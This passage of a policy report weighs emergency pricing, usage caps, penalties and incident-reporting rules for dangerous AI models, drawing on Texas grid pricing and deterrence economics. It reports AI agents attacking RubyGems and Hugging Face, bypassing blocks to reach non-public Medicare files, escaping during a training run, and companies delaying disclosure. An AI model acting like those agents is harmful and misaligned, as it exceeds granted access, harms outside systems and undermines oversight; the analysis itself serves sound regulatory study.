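Some customers would not notice a higher price. A subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee is not charged per request, so the developer would have to shrink the subscriber's allowance instead. An agent working overnight would keep spending unless its owner had set a limit, so the surcharge could leave the owner with a large bill without reducing use at all. A sensible law would require developers to warn customers and pause agents when the price jumped.

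AI companies have little experience with prices that follow demand. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, examined prices listed on a large model router, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. On 31 October 2026, the median price was half the standard price for work that could wait and double for priority service. These ratios stay the same whether the chips are busy or idle. When too many requests arrive, companies generally ration the cheaper service with queues and limits on each customer.

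### How Texas prices a shortage

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. ERCOT's *Grid Insights Energy Only Wholesale Market* (2025) compares its prices to those of a ride-hailing app, which rise when demand surges so that more drivers come out. ERCOT also keeps spare generating capacity in reserve in case a power station fails. As these reserves shrink, it adds a scarcity charge to the wholesale price. Slides from ERCOT (2018) give the basic formula:

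value of reserves = *V* × *P*

*V* is the value of lost load, an estimate of what it costs consumers to lose a megawatt-hour of electricity they wanted. *P* is the probability that the grid operator will have to cut off some customers at the current level of reserves. If *V* is $5,000 and *P* is 2%, the formula gives $100 per megawatt-hour. If *P* rises to 50%, it gives $2,500. The price therefore starts to rise before anyone loses power.

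For a dangerous model, the equivalent charge would be the size of the possible harm multiplied by the probability that one more unit of use would cause it. If an extra million tokens had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a $1 billion disaster, the right charge would be $1. If the chance were one in ten million, it would be $100. ERCOT can estimate *P* from years of records on demand and power-station failures. Nobody has comparable records for AI emergencies, so an official could not tell those two probabilities apart.

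Taxes meant to match AI's social costs have another drawback. In the theoretical model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), such taxes do not produce the best outcome when developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot observe their beliefs. The paper recommends choosing between immediate release and a limited trial, then using the trial's results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

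### Winter Storm Uri

In February 2021, a severe winter storm knocked out more than 52 gigawatts of Texas generating capacity while demand for heating soared. Early on 15 February, ERCOT, the grid operator, began ordering blackouts to keep the grid from collapsing. The wholesale price should have risen to its legal maximum of $9,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with an average of about $26 in 2020. Instead, it fell as low as $1,200. The Supreme Court of Texas' *Pub. Util. Comm'n of Tex v. Luminant Energy Co*, a summary by court staff, explains that the pricing algorithm did not account for the blackouts. It treated customers whom ERCOT had cut off as if they no longer wanted electricity.

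The state's Public Utility Commission responded by ordering ERCOT to set the price at the maximum. The price was $9,000 for more than 64 hours in total, according to the *2021 State of the Market Report for the ERCOT Electricity Markets* (2022) by Potomac Economics, the independent monitor that the state pays to watch the market.

The dispute was about when the high price should have ended. ERCOT lifted the last blackout orders just before midnight on 17 February but kept the price at the maximum for another 32 hours, Rappler reported. The monitor called this a $16 billion error and asked the commission to reverse it. A week later, it added that a correction would not save consumers $16 billion, because utilities' own power stations and electricity bought in advance had met much of the demand, S&P Global reported.

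The commission refused to change the prices because companies had already made decisions based on them, and a correction would have helped some and ruined others. "You don't know who you're hurting," commissioner Arthur D'Andrea said, according to The Texas Tribune (2021). Companies failed to pay more than $3 billion they owed ERCOT. Several electricity retailers had to leave the market, and a large cooperative filed for bankruptcy.

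Texas had a safeguard against long periods of high prices, but it failed too. Once a new power station built for peak demand would have earned three times its annual cost, the maximum price was supposed to fall to $2,000 or 50 times the price of natural gas, whichever was higher. The market passed that point on 16 February. By then gas had risen from about $3 per unit to more than $400, so the maximum could have risen to $20,000 instead of falling, and the commission suspended the safeguard.

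Texas has since removed the link to gas prices and, from January 2022, cut the maximum to $5,000. It also made the scarcity charge rise earlier, while the grid still has more reserves. RTO Insider's *operating reserve demand curve (ORDC)* describes a larger change due in December 2025, under which ERCOT would schedule energy and reserves together every few minutes. Each type of reserve would then have its own price curve, according to slides from ESIG.

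The legal dispute over the $9,000 price lasted more than three years. An appeals court ruled that the commission had no power to set it, but the Texas Supreme Court upheld the orders in June 2024, as Locke Lord's *Texas Supreme Court Issues Electric Opinion on PUC Orders* (2024) reports. According to Reed Smith, the court accepted that market pricing must sometimes give way to grid reliability. It also held that regulators could recalculate the prices but did not have to.

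A high price could not thaw frozen equipment or supply missing fuel, so ERCOT still had to cut customers off. An AI law that copied the Texas system would also need a way to order restrictions on use. It should set the maximum surcharge in advance and end the surcharge automatically when the declared emergency ends. The maximum should not depend on anything the emergency could push up, such as the cost of renting chips.

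### What Texas SB 6 does

Texas now relies on compulsion for its largest new electricity users. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers sites that draw 75 megawatts or more, as many AI data centres do. Those that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility reduce or cut their supply when ERCOT orders blackouts, with exceptions for some critical industrial customers.

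SB 6 protects the grid from power shortages, so ERCOT could not use it to stop rogue agents running in a Texas data centre on a mild day with plenty of electricity. Even during a shortage, the data centre might start its own generators and keep the agents running, or the developer might move them to another state.

The law has one idea worth copying, that the equipment must be in place before the site connects. A federal AI law could require developers to have a tested way to isolate a model before they start selling it.

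### Why a limit can beat a price

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked when a regulator should set a price and let people choose how much to do, and when it should fix the amount directly. The answer depends on what the regulator doesn't know. In an AI emergency, an official would not know how much customers would pay to keep using the model. If they valued it more than expected, a surcharge would leave use too high. A limit would hold use steady but might block valuable work.

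Adapted to this case, Weitzman's formula is:

Δ = σ² × (*b* − *h*) / (2*b*²)

Δ is the average net benefit of a surcharge minus that of a limit. σ² is the average squared error in the official's estimate of what customers will pay. *b* is the rate at which the value of one more task falls as use grows, and *h* is the rate at which the harm from one more task rises. Δ is positive, which favours the surcharge, if *b* is larger than *h*, and negative if *h* is larger. The formula assumes that both rates are constant and that the official sets the surcharge or limit at the best level for expected demand.

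Suppose the first task in an hour is worth $12, and each additional million tasks lowers the value of the next one by $1, so *b* is 1. The official's estimate of what customers will pay is equally likely to be $2 too high or $2 too low, so σ² is 4. For simplicity, suppose the service is normally free.

If the harm from the next task starts at zero and rises by $3 for each million tasks, *h* is 3. The best surcharge is $9, and the official expects customers to run 3 million tasks an hour at that price. But if customers value each task $2 more than expected, they will run 5 million, and the last one will do $15 of harm. Δ is 4 × (1 − 3) / 2, or −4, so a limit of 3 million tasks is better by an average of $4 million an hour. If the harm rises by 50 cents for each million tasks, Δ is +1, and the surcharge is better by an average of $1 million an hour.

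In an AI emergency, harm could rise much more steeply than in either case. A hospital network might withstand 1,000 attacking agents but collapse under 1,200. A surcharge might unexpectedly leave 1,200 running, while a limit of 800 would leave some room for error. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof similarly favours caps for harms that jump suddenly and taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as job losses.

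In *Price vs Quantity*, lecture slides on Weitzman's result, Bourany (2023) notes that uncertainty about the harm does not affect the comparison between a surcharge and a limit. This holds only if harm and demand are unrelated. Agents caught in a loop may send more requests while doing more damage. A surcharge would then allow the most use when use was most dangerous, which strengthens the case for a limit.

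Weitzman's comparison assumes that the most valuable tasks go ahead under a limit, but a simple queue might process party invitations before a bank's fraud checks. Officials could reserve places for critical users or auction the right to run a fixed number of tasks. *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) proposes tradable permits for computing power, weighted by risk. A permit market sets a price while keeping the limit, but the government would have to build it long before an emergency.

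### A shortage of safe capacity

Suppose officials shut down one developer's model, and its customers rush to a rival's model that is safe but has too few chips. Each extra request then makes someone else wait, which is a small and fairly predictable harm. If the price rose, a company might process its old invoices overnight, leaving more chips for a bank that has to check payments immediately.

Zhu tested flexible prices in a simulation of 512 AI chips serving three models for a week. Every 15 minutes, a program could change the price of work that could wait. The week included a surge of users after a model launch and a request from the grid operator to use less power. The program kept the promised speed for customers who needed immediate answers through both events, and profit was 7.4% higher than with a fixed half-price discount.

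However, prices produced most of the gain only on ordinary days. During the surge and the power shortage, most of the gain came from moving chips and power between models. The simulation also covered only one company trying to maximise its profit, and it included no dangerous model to restrict. In a shortage, a developer might therefore help its customers more by reallocating its chips than by raising prices, and it could do either without a government surcharge.

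Nobody knows exactly how much a surcharge would reduce use. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate that a 10% price increase reduces use by slightly more than 10% in the short run, but they call the estimate preliminary. If each 1% increase in price cut use by 1.1%, even when the total increase was very large, a fivefold price would cut use by about 83%. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on the router OpenRouter, describes demand overall as inelastic, meaning that use changes relatively little when the price does. An official who had to cut use by a set amount could not rely on either finding.

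Customers can also switch models. If only one model carried the surcharge, many would move to a competitor, which would help if the competitor had a safe model and spare chips. If every commercial model carried it, some would run an open-weight model on their own machines. As felipecalerof points out, this option limits how high any tax on AI use can be.

### Compute prices and the race to develop AI

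A charge on computing power could also affect how developers divide it between making a model more capable and making it safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled this choice as a race. Each developer buys compute at a set price and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. A disaster wipes out the prize and hurts everyone. The two main equations are:

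*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

*p* is a developer's performance, and *s* is its odds of not causing a disaster. *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the amounts of compute it uses for performance and safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive that compute is, and α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to more of it. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as its performance improves.

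The main result for identical developers is that a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so θ has to exceed 1, and a price increase makes every developer halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the weaker models are so much easier to make safe that each developer's odds of avoiding disaster improve by 41%. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety work matters more, and the odds fall by 16%. The same price increase can therefore help or hurt depending on θ, which nobody has measured reliably for frontier AI.

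Charging developers different prices complicates this further. In the model, a large enough discount for one developer can make disaster almost impossible, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety, but a moderate discount can make disaster more likely. A surcharge that exempted one developer would work like a discount for that developer, so officials should not assume that exempting the most careful company would make the race safer.

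Jensen and colleagues could not prove their main claims mathematically, so they checked them by computer for selected values. The developers in their model make one decision, know everything about one another and cannot leave the race. The model also describes a race to develop AI, not the use of AI that has already been built, so it offers little guidance on a week-long surcharge.

A charge on all compute also makes safety work more expensive. Monitoring like OpenAI's needs a lot of computing power, so a developer facing a fivefold compute price might monitor less during an emergency. The government could exempt monitoring and safety tests, but inspectors would then have to stop companies from labelling ordinary work as safety work.

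### Who would pay, and who would profit

The most serious objection to emergency pricing is that the most dangerous users may be the most willing to pay. A criminal who expects to extort $1 million from a hospital would hardly care if inference cost $10,000 instead of $2,000, and someone using a stolen account would not pay at all. The surcharge could speed up the attacker's service by driving away thousands of harmless customers.

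A rogue agent might not respond to the price either. The blogger thezvi argues in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* that a tax would not help against a system that was rapidly getting out of control. At best, an outside supplier would cut the agent off when it stopped paying.

Even when a surcharge works, it mainly affects how much people use a model. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that insurance premiums that price AI risk crudely can influence the amount of activity but may do little to make companies more careful. Blocking suspicious accounts acts directly on the danger, so officials should try that before charging everyone more.

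Another objection is that a developer could profit from the emergency. Suppose it earns $10 million a day and spends half of that on costs that vary with use. If the price rose fivefold and use fell by 83%, it would take in about $8.5 million and spend only about $850,000. Its daily profit would rise from $5 million to almost $7.7 million. Competition normally stops a developer from raising its prices this far, but a surcharge on every company would remove that limit.

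Profits from a crisis do not prove that anyone caused it. Potomac Economics found no evidence that companies used their market power to push up prices during Winter Storm Uri. But unlike a power company in a storm, an AI developer has considerable influence over whether its own model causes an emergency.

The simplest solution is to pay the surcharge into a public fund. In the same example, the fund would receive about $6.8 million a day, and the developer's profit would fall to about $850,000. The money could compensate victims or pay for hospitals' backup systems. Christoph suggests spending the money from permit auctions on AI infrastructure and auditors in emerging economies. But officials might be slow to end an emergency that brings in money, so the law should reserve the fund for specific purposes and give the surcharge an expiry date.

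Poorer users would lose access first. *State of AI* found that businesses with critical tasks will pay high prices, while hobbyists are very sensitive to cost. A bank could keep generating marketing slogans at five times the normal price, while a student who used the model to translate her parents' medical letters might have to stop. If the government shared the fund equally among the public, a payment next month would not help her translate a letter today. It would be better to give everyone a small daily allowance at the normal price and apply the surcharge only above it. Developers would then need to check identities to stop people from opening several accounts for extra allowances.

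## Would these powers deter emergencies, or teach companies to hide them?

An emergency power can change what a developer does long before any official uses it. A company that fears a shutdown has a reason to spend money on preventing emergencies, but also a reason to keep quiet about any incident that might lead to a shutdown. Which reason is stronger depends mostly on how likely officials are to discover the incident themselves, and on how they treat a company that tells them first.

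### What a threatened shutdown is worth

*Crime and Punishment* (1968), by the economist Gary Becker, set out the basic theory of deterrence. As in the earlier formula for fines, people weigh what they would gain from an offence against the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Becker argued that because catching offenders is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, a government can save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. This approach may appeal to a government with few people able to inspect a frontier AI company, but heavier fines also give the company more to gain from avoiding detection.

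A developer that earns about $64 million a day in profit from one model, as in the earlier example about fines, would lose $1.93 billion in a 30-day shutdown. Suppose it has a 5% chance each year of an emergency that leads to such a shutdown, and that better monitoring of its agents would cut the chance to 2% at a cost of $100 million a year. The monitoring would save an average of 3% of $1.93 billion, or about $58 million a year, so a company that cared only about money would not buy it.

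A $2 billion penalty for causing the emergency would raise the company's loss to $3.93 billion each time. The monitoring would then be worth about $118 million to the company, so buying it would make sense. Any penalty above about $1.4 billion would be enough.

The probabilities and the penalty are hypothetical, and no developer could measure its own probabilities so exactly. The fines in the two House bills apply to broken duties and disobeyed orders, so a company that followed every rule and still caused an emergency would probably owe nothing under them.

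### When the harm is more than the company owns

Raising a penalty above what a company can pay does not deter it any further. Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a firm tends to take too little care when it could cause more harm than its assets would cover, because it can't lose more than those assets. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets could cause a $500 billion disaster. A precaution that cut the chance by three percentage points would be worth $15 billion to the public but only $600 million to the developer, so the developer would refuse to spend $1 billion on it.

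Friedman (2025) argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that no AI company could pay for a true catastrophe. He compares the possible damage with that of Hurricane Katrina, which cost an estimated $125 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He proposes that the other frontier developers should pay whatever the responsible company can't. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which officials might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

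If a disaster did $125 billion of damage and the responsible developer could pay only $25 billion, the other developers would owe the remaining $100 billion. A rival with a 30% share would owe $30 billion. If a $100 million precaution at the responsible company cut the chance of that disaster by three percentage points, it would save the rival an expected $900 million, so the rival would gain even if it paid for the precaution. Friedman expects such companies to share safety tools and agree to outside audits.

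A developer might take more risks if its competitors shared the cost. Friedman's main answer is that the others should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. He accepts that bankrupting a developer might sometimes be unwise, for example if it was close to a major advance in safety. In that case, the others could pay sooner and recover the money over time.

Friedman acknowledges that his idea depends on courts finding the first developer liable, which is far from certain for harm done by autonomous agents. The idea could also give the whole industry a reason to stay silent. A rival would have good reason to press a careless company to improve before a disaster, but if the rival privately learned that a disaster had happened, exposing the company could cost the rival $30 billion.

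### A threat the government may not carry out

Deterrence also fails if the company doesn't believe the threat. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott illustrated this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) with the example of a flood plain. A government can discourage people from living on the plain by announcing that it will never build flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the sensible choice, and people foresee this, so they build anyway.

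A widely used AI model puts an official in the same position. Before an emergency, the threat of a 30-day shutdown encourages the developer to be careful. Afterward, a shutdown can no longer change the developer's earlier decisions, and it might cut off hospitals and banks. The official would be tempted to accept a quick repair and leave the model on. If the developer in the example saw only a one-in-four chance that the government would carry out its threat, the monitoring would be worth about $14 million to it instead of $58 million.

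The developer can also weaken the threat of a shutdown by becoming harder to replace. Each hospital that comes to depend on its model increases the harm a shutdown would do to the public. A company might therefore lower its risk of being shut down without making its model any safer.

The June export order is weak evidence that officials would go through with a shutdown, because it targeted foreign users and left Anthropic's other models running. Nobody has yet tested whether an official would knowingly cut off every user of a model that had no good substitute.

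Kydland and Prescott wanted governments to bind themselves to rules in advance. Congress could make a shutdown mandatory after certain findings, but that would force officials to order one even when it would do more harm than the model. It would be better to make the threatened shutdown less harmful. If essential customers kept tested backups, an official could switch the model off with less fear of the consequences. A fine on the developer is also easier to impose than a shutdown because it leaves the hospital's service running.

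### When hiding pays

Now suppose the emergency, or something close to it, has already happened and only the developer's staff know. If the company reports it, officials will certainly impose the 30-day shutdown, which costs the company $1.93 billion. If the company says nothing, there is a 40% chance that officials will find out and impose the same shutdown. Hiding the incident therefore costs $772 million on average, over $1.1 billion less than reporting it.

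The law could add a penalty for concealment. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, the extra penalty must satisfy:

*X* > *S* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

*X* is the extra penalty, *S* is what the company loses by reporting, and *q* is the chance that officials discover a hidden incident. With *S* at $1.93 billion and *q* at 40%, *X* must exceed about $2.9 billion. The answer changes greatly with the chance of discovery:

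| Chance of discovery | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | $7.7 billion |
| 40% | $2.9 billion |
| 70% | $830 million |
| 90% | $210 million |

The $2 billion penalty from the earlier example makes this problem worse. If a company must pay it even after reporting an emergency, reporting costs $3.93 billion, and the extra penalty for hiding has to rise to about $5.9 billion. Without that extra penalty, a company planning to hide would expect to pay only 40% of the $3.93 billion. Monitoring would then be worth about $47 million to the company, which would again refuse to spend $100 million on it.

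Penalties also need to rise with the seriousness of the offence. George Stigler pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that if a minor offence carries the same punishment as a major one, an offender has no reason to stop at the minor one. A company that is a day late with a report should still be much better off sending it than staying silent, and one that has stayed silent should be better off than one that deletes its logs. A daily fine deals only with lateness, but under federal criminal law, someone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison.

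In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proposed a lower fine for offenders who report themselves, set slightly below what they would expect to pay if they kept quiet. If the full fine is $1 billion and the chance of discovery is 40%, a company that reports itself pays just under $400 million. This gives the company a reason to report, but the offence still costs it almost as much on average as it would without the discount. The government also saves the cost of an investigation.

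An official can't shorten a shutdown in the same way if the model is still dangerous. But early reports often make a smaller response possible. In the example, reporting would cost the company less than hiding if it led to a shutdown of less than 12 days, even with no extra penalty. An official who promised to start with the mildest adequate restriction might therefore get more reports than one who threatened larger fines.

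Leniency still wouldn't give the company enough reason to buy the monitoring, which would be worth only $23 million to it if the shutdown lasted 12 days. To make the company both buy the monitoring and report its emergencies, the law would have to impose costs of more than $3.3 billion when it reported one and more than $8.3 billion when officials caught it hiding one. If officials had a 90% chance of discovering a hidden emergency, the second figure would fall to about $3.7 billion. Better detection would therefore reduce the need for the enormous fines that Becker's low-cost approach relies on.

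### What companies must report, and when

In July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed reporting laws. Nathaniel Moran, who later co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, proposed a federal reporting duty in the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a US House bill dated 23 June 2026. In November, a panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended a much shorter reporting deadline for California, CalMatters reported.

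| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Law | "Without undue delay" |
| Kill Switch Act | Bill | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bill | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
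| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | 7 days, or sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm |
| California panel | Recommendation | 48 hours |

The same panel recommended letting California officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on both ideas. If legislators adopt both, companies will have to report sooner and have more to lose by reporting, so how the bill treats companies that come forward will matter a great deal.

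A short deadline achieves little if the law doesn't cover the incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that European law defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Legislators wrote that definition for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects, so the reporting duty, read literally, may not have covered the July attack.

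OpenAI reported that attack to the EU's AI Office anyway. Serious cybersecurity breaches are reportable under the European Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, but neither document binds a court. It is also unclear whether the reporting duty covers models that a company has never sold in Europe. LawAI thinks the attack was probably covered because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, played a smaller part in it. An attack by research models alone might not have been covered.

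California's law, SB 53, has a similar gap. A company must report a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights only if it causes death or injury. It must report a model that deceives its developer only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which is hard to judge and therefore easy to dispute. The report can be a short description, and SB 53 gives the state's emergency office no power to demand more. LawAI wants the law to list events that anyone can observe, such as a model carrying out a cyberattack, and to require companies to report them whether or not they cause harm.

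A company can also avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Most deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so poor monitoring can keep it within the law. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a developer that does fewer assessments has less to send. LawAI therefore recommends a separate duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without such a duty, a heavier penalty for concealment could lead managers to cut back on monitoring, which would be worse than having no penalty.

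### RubyGems and Medicare

Two attacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026 came to light long after they happened. The first was against RubyGems, which distributes software written in the programming language Ruby. On 11 May, agents began flooding it with malicious packages, and it had to suspend new sign-ups for several days. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that the agents ran their own code on a related site's servers, mostly to collect public documents from British local governments. They also tried to steal users' access keys, but it is unclear whether they succeeded.

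RubyGems noticed the attack at once but didn't know who was behind it. Four months later, the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, traced it to OpenAI. Many packages had "oai" in their name or author field, and the agents had used the same methods as another group of OpenAI agents. OpenAI then confirmed the agents were its own but said they were doing "benign tasks", according to CNA's *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them. LawAI says OpenAI didn't report the attack to the EU's AI Office either.

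In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) offers two explanations for why OpenAI didn't tell RubyGems about the attack. Either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face break-in, or it knew and chose not to disclose it. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. A penalty for concealment might have changed the decision of a company that knew, but it wouldn't have helped if the company didn't know, in which case the remedy is better logs and a duty to search them.

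In Australia, OpenAI did find the problem itself. On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicine got around blocks on a government statistics website for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached files that were not public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The company noticed the breach during a review in August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, according to *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* in Tom's Hardware. The message went to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day.

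OpenAI told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*) that it had spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". Some delay is reasonable, since wrongly blaming its own agents would waste the victim's time, but the company could have sent a short warning first and the details later. OpenAI's new reporting framework, published on 16 September, puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track", though the company says it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible.

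The Australian government did not do much better. The agency took five days to pass the email to the national cyber security centre, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show further delays in Canberra. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered investigators to find out why government systems had not detected the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

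OpenAI may not have broken a reporting rule in either case. Nobody was physically injured, so SB 53 probably didn't apply, and it is uncertain whether the EU's reporting duty did. Moran's bill would probably have covered the Medicare breach if the Commerce Department had designated the model, because the agent gained unauthorised access during a test that was not meant to provoke it. If OpenAI had told Commerce on the day it told Australia, the report would have been at most 33 days late, and the fine would have been at most $66 million at the bill's maximum of $2 million a day. At that rate, fines on a company hiding the emergency in the earlier example would take almost four years to reach $2.9 billion.

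These two cases also suggest that victims may seldom find out on their own what happened or who was responsible. RubyGems couldn't identify its attacker, and Australia hadn't noticed the breach. The 40% chance of discovery in the example could be too high for incidents like these, though nobody can count the ones that remain hidden.

### Near misses

Emergencies are rare, so a careless company might go years without facing a penalty. Near misses are more common. If the law fined companies for them, careless companies would pay more often and in amounts they could afford, which would ease the problem Shavell identified. But a near miss may leave no victim to complain. If a company had to pay $50 million for reporting one, and hiding it carried only a 10% chance of discovery, the company would stay silent unless being caught cost more than $500 million.

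Moran's bill avoids this by fining a company for failing to report a near miss, not for the near miss itself. The duty applies only where serious harm was likely and was prevented by luck, such as an attacker's lack of skill. If the developer's own safeguards stopped the harm, it doesn't have to report under this provision. That rewards good safeguards, but officials wouldn't find out when a safeguard had barely worked.

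On 20 September, human reviewers at OpenAI allegedly took two hours to stop a training run after an agent escaped. OpenAI could argue that this was not a near miss under the bill because the reviewers were one of its safeguards. The company would probably still have had to report it, because another provision covers models that get around safeguards, and that provision's exception for tests doesn't clearly cover a training run.

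The bill also protects companies that report. Courts couldn't use a report as evidence against the company that sent it, and governments couldn't use the information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement case. Governments could still punish the underlying conduct if they found independent evidence. But the Commerce Secretary or another agency could use a report to prevent a risk to public safety, which seems to include ordering a shutdown. In the example, the bill would remove part of the fear of penalties but leave the $1.93 billion that made hiding attractive.

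LawAI suggests that the EU could offer companies that report incidents a "safe harbour" from sanctions, as aviation does. A milder version would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Either would work best for near misses, where officials mainly need information and may have no reason to restrict the model.

### Raising the chance of discovery

Employees are most likely to know about a hidden incident. California's panel wants to extend the state's protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. Earlier, a group of state attorneys general asked OpenAI to protect staff who report harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If such protections raised the chance of discovery from 40% to 70%, the penalty needed to make hiding unprofitable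 would fall by more than two-thirds.

Governments can also pay private inspectors, but how they pay them matters. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) simulated a market in which private regulators choose between cheap and careful inspection. AI companies see that choice before deciding whether to behave safely. Over time, regulators and companies each tend to copy their most successful peers. In the main simulations, careful regulators caught 60% of unsafe companies, and cheap ones caught none.

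The researchers first tried paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they caught. This failed because companies behaved well when they saw a careful regulator, so careful regulators caught nobody and had no income. Regulators learned to inspect cheaply, and companies went back to cutting corners. The alternative was to pay every regulator and take the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct it should have found. Under these "vigilant incentives", many regulators chose careful inspection, provided the payment covered its extra cost. But the incentives sometimes slowed companies down when the risks were low.

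Similarly, a careless verifier could lose its licence under FRONTIER, but the developer would choose and pay the verifier. A METR employee told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies, and the state's panel suggested that officials might assign auditors instead. Both FRONTIER and the simulated scheme still need someone to discover what the inspector missed. Bova and colleagues say the government must keep a strong monitoring capacity of its own. In the RubyGems case, a small non-profit found the connection.

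### California's suit against OpenAI

A government can also deter carelessness by suing after an incident. California filed its case over the Hugging Face attack in San Francisco Superior Court, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The state alleges that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that it couldn't reliably contain them.

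California's complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding the full list of incidents. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told NPR that it had worked constructively with the state and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had found (KPBS, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

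The possible penalty depends mostly on what a court counts as a violation. At $2,500 per violation for each of two OpenAI entities, the 80 alleged losses of control would cost $400,000 if each counted once. If the court found that the company had misled a million customers about safety and counted each customer as a violation, the penalty could reach $5 billion. An injunction might matter more than the money, because it could require OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

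Other developers could draw opposite lessons from the case. California treats the alleged stonewalling as a separate wrong, which makes silence look risky. But the state says OpenAI itself admitted the figure of 80, which is now one of the most damaging claims in the complaint. A cautious lawyer at another company might therefore keep future answers as short as possible. The state could reduce that effect by giving visible credit to companies that answer fully.

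Federal prosecutors might also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. LawAI thinks they would have an arguable case, but a court would first have to decide whether a company can have the necessary intent when its AI agents acted against its wishes. LawAI recommends that Congress extend the law to developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents. The law would then punish recklessness even when the agents did little damage.

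### Will companies stop at the legal minimum?

Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute critic of the Kill Switch Act, told Reason that regulation can produce a "false baseline of safety", where companies do only what the law requires when they might otherwise have competed to be the safest. Some companies in the simulation by Bova and colleagues behave roughly like this, being careful only when they know a good inspector is watching.

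The objection assumes that competition would have taken companies above the minimum. OpenAI's record in 2026 is evidence against that. No law specified how it should monitor agents in internal tests, and after the Hugging Face attack it admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its researchers thought important. A legal minimum would at least have applied to the company that was doing less. Thierer could answer that OpenAI has since improved its monitoring without a new law, but it did so after the attack.

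Lawmakers can also keep raising the minimum requirements. LawAI wants to let California's emergency office add new kinds of reportable incidents without waiting for the legislature. The vigilant incentives in the simulation are meant to encourage inspectors to keep improving their methods as AI changes.

Thierer's point is strongest against rules that require particular equipment. A company could build the off switch the Kill Switch Act requires, pass every inspection of it, and still fail to notice that its agents were attacking someone. A penalty for the harm itself reduces this problem, because the developer in the first example would gain from any affordable precaution that made an emergency sufficiently less likely, whether or not a regulator had thought of it.

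## What have emergency powers achieved in other industries?

No government is publicly known to have used an emergency power written for AI to stop a frontier model, so evidence about how well such powers work has to come from other industries. That evidence includes Texas's electricity prices, Superfund's penalties, and cases from banking, stock markets, aviation and nuclear power in which an official or an automatic rule had to stop something quickly.

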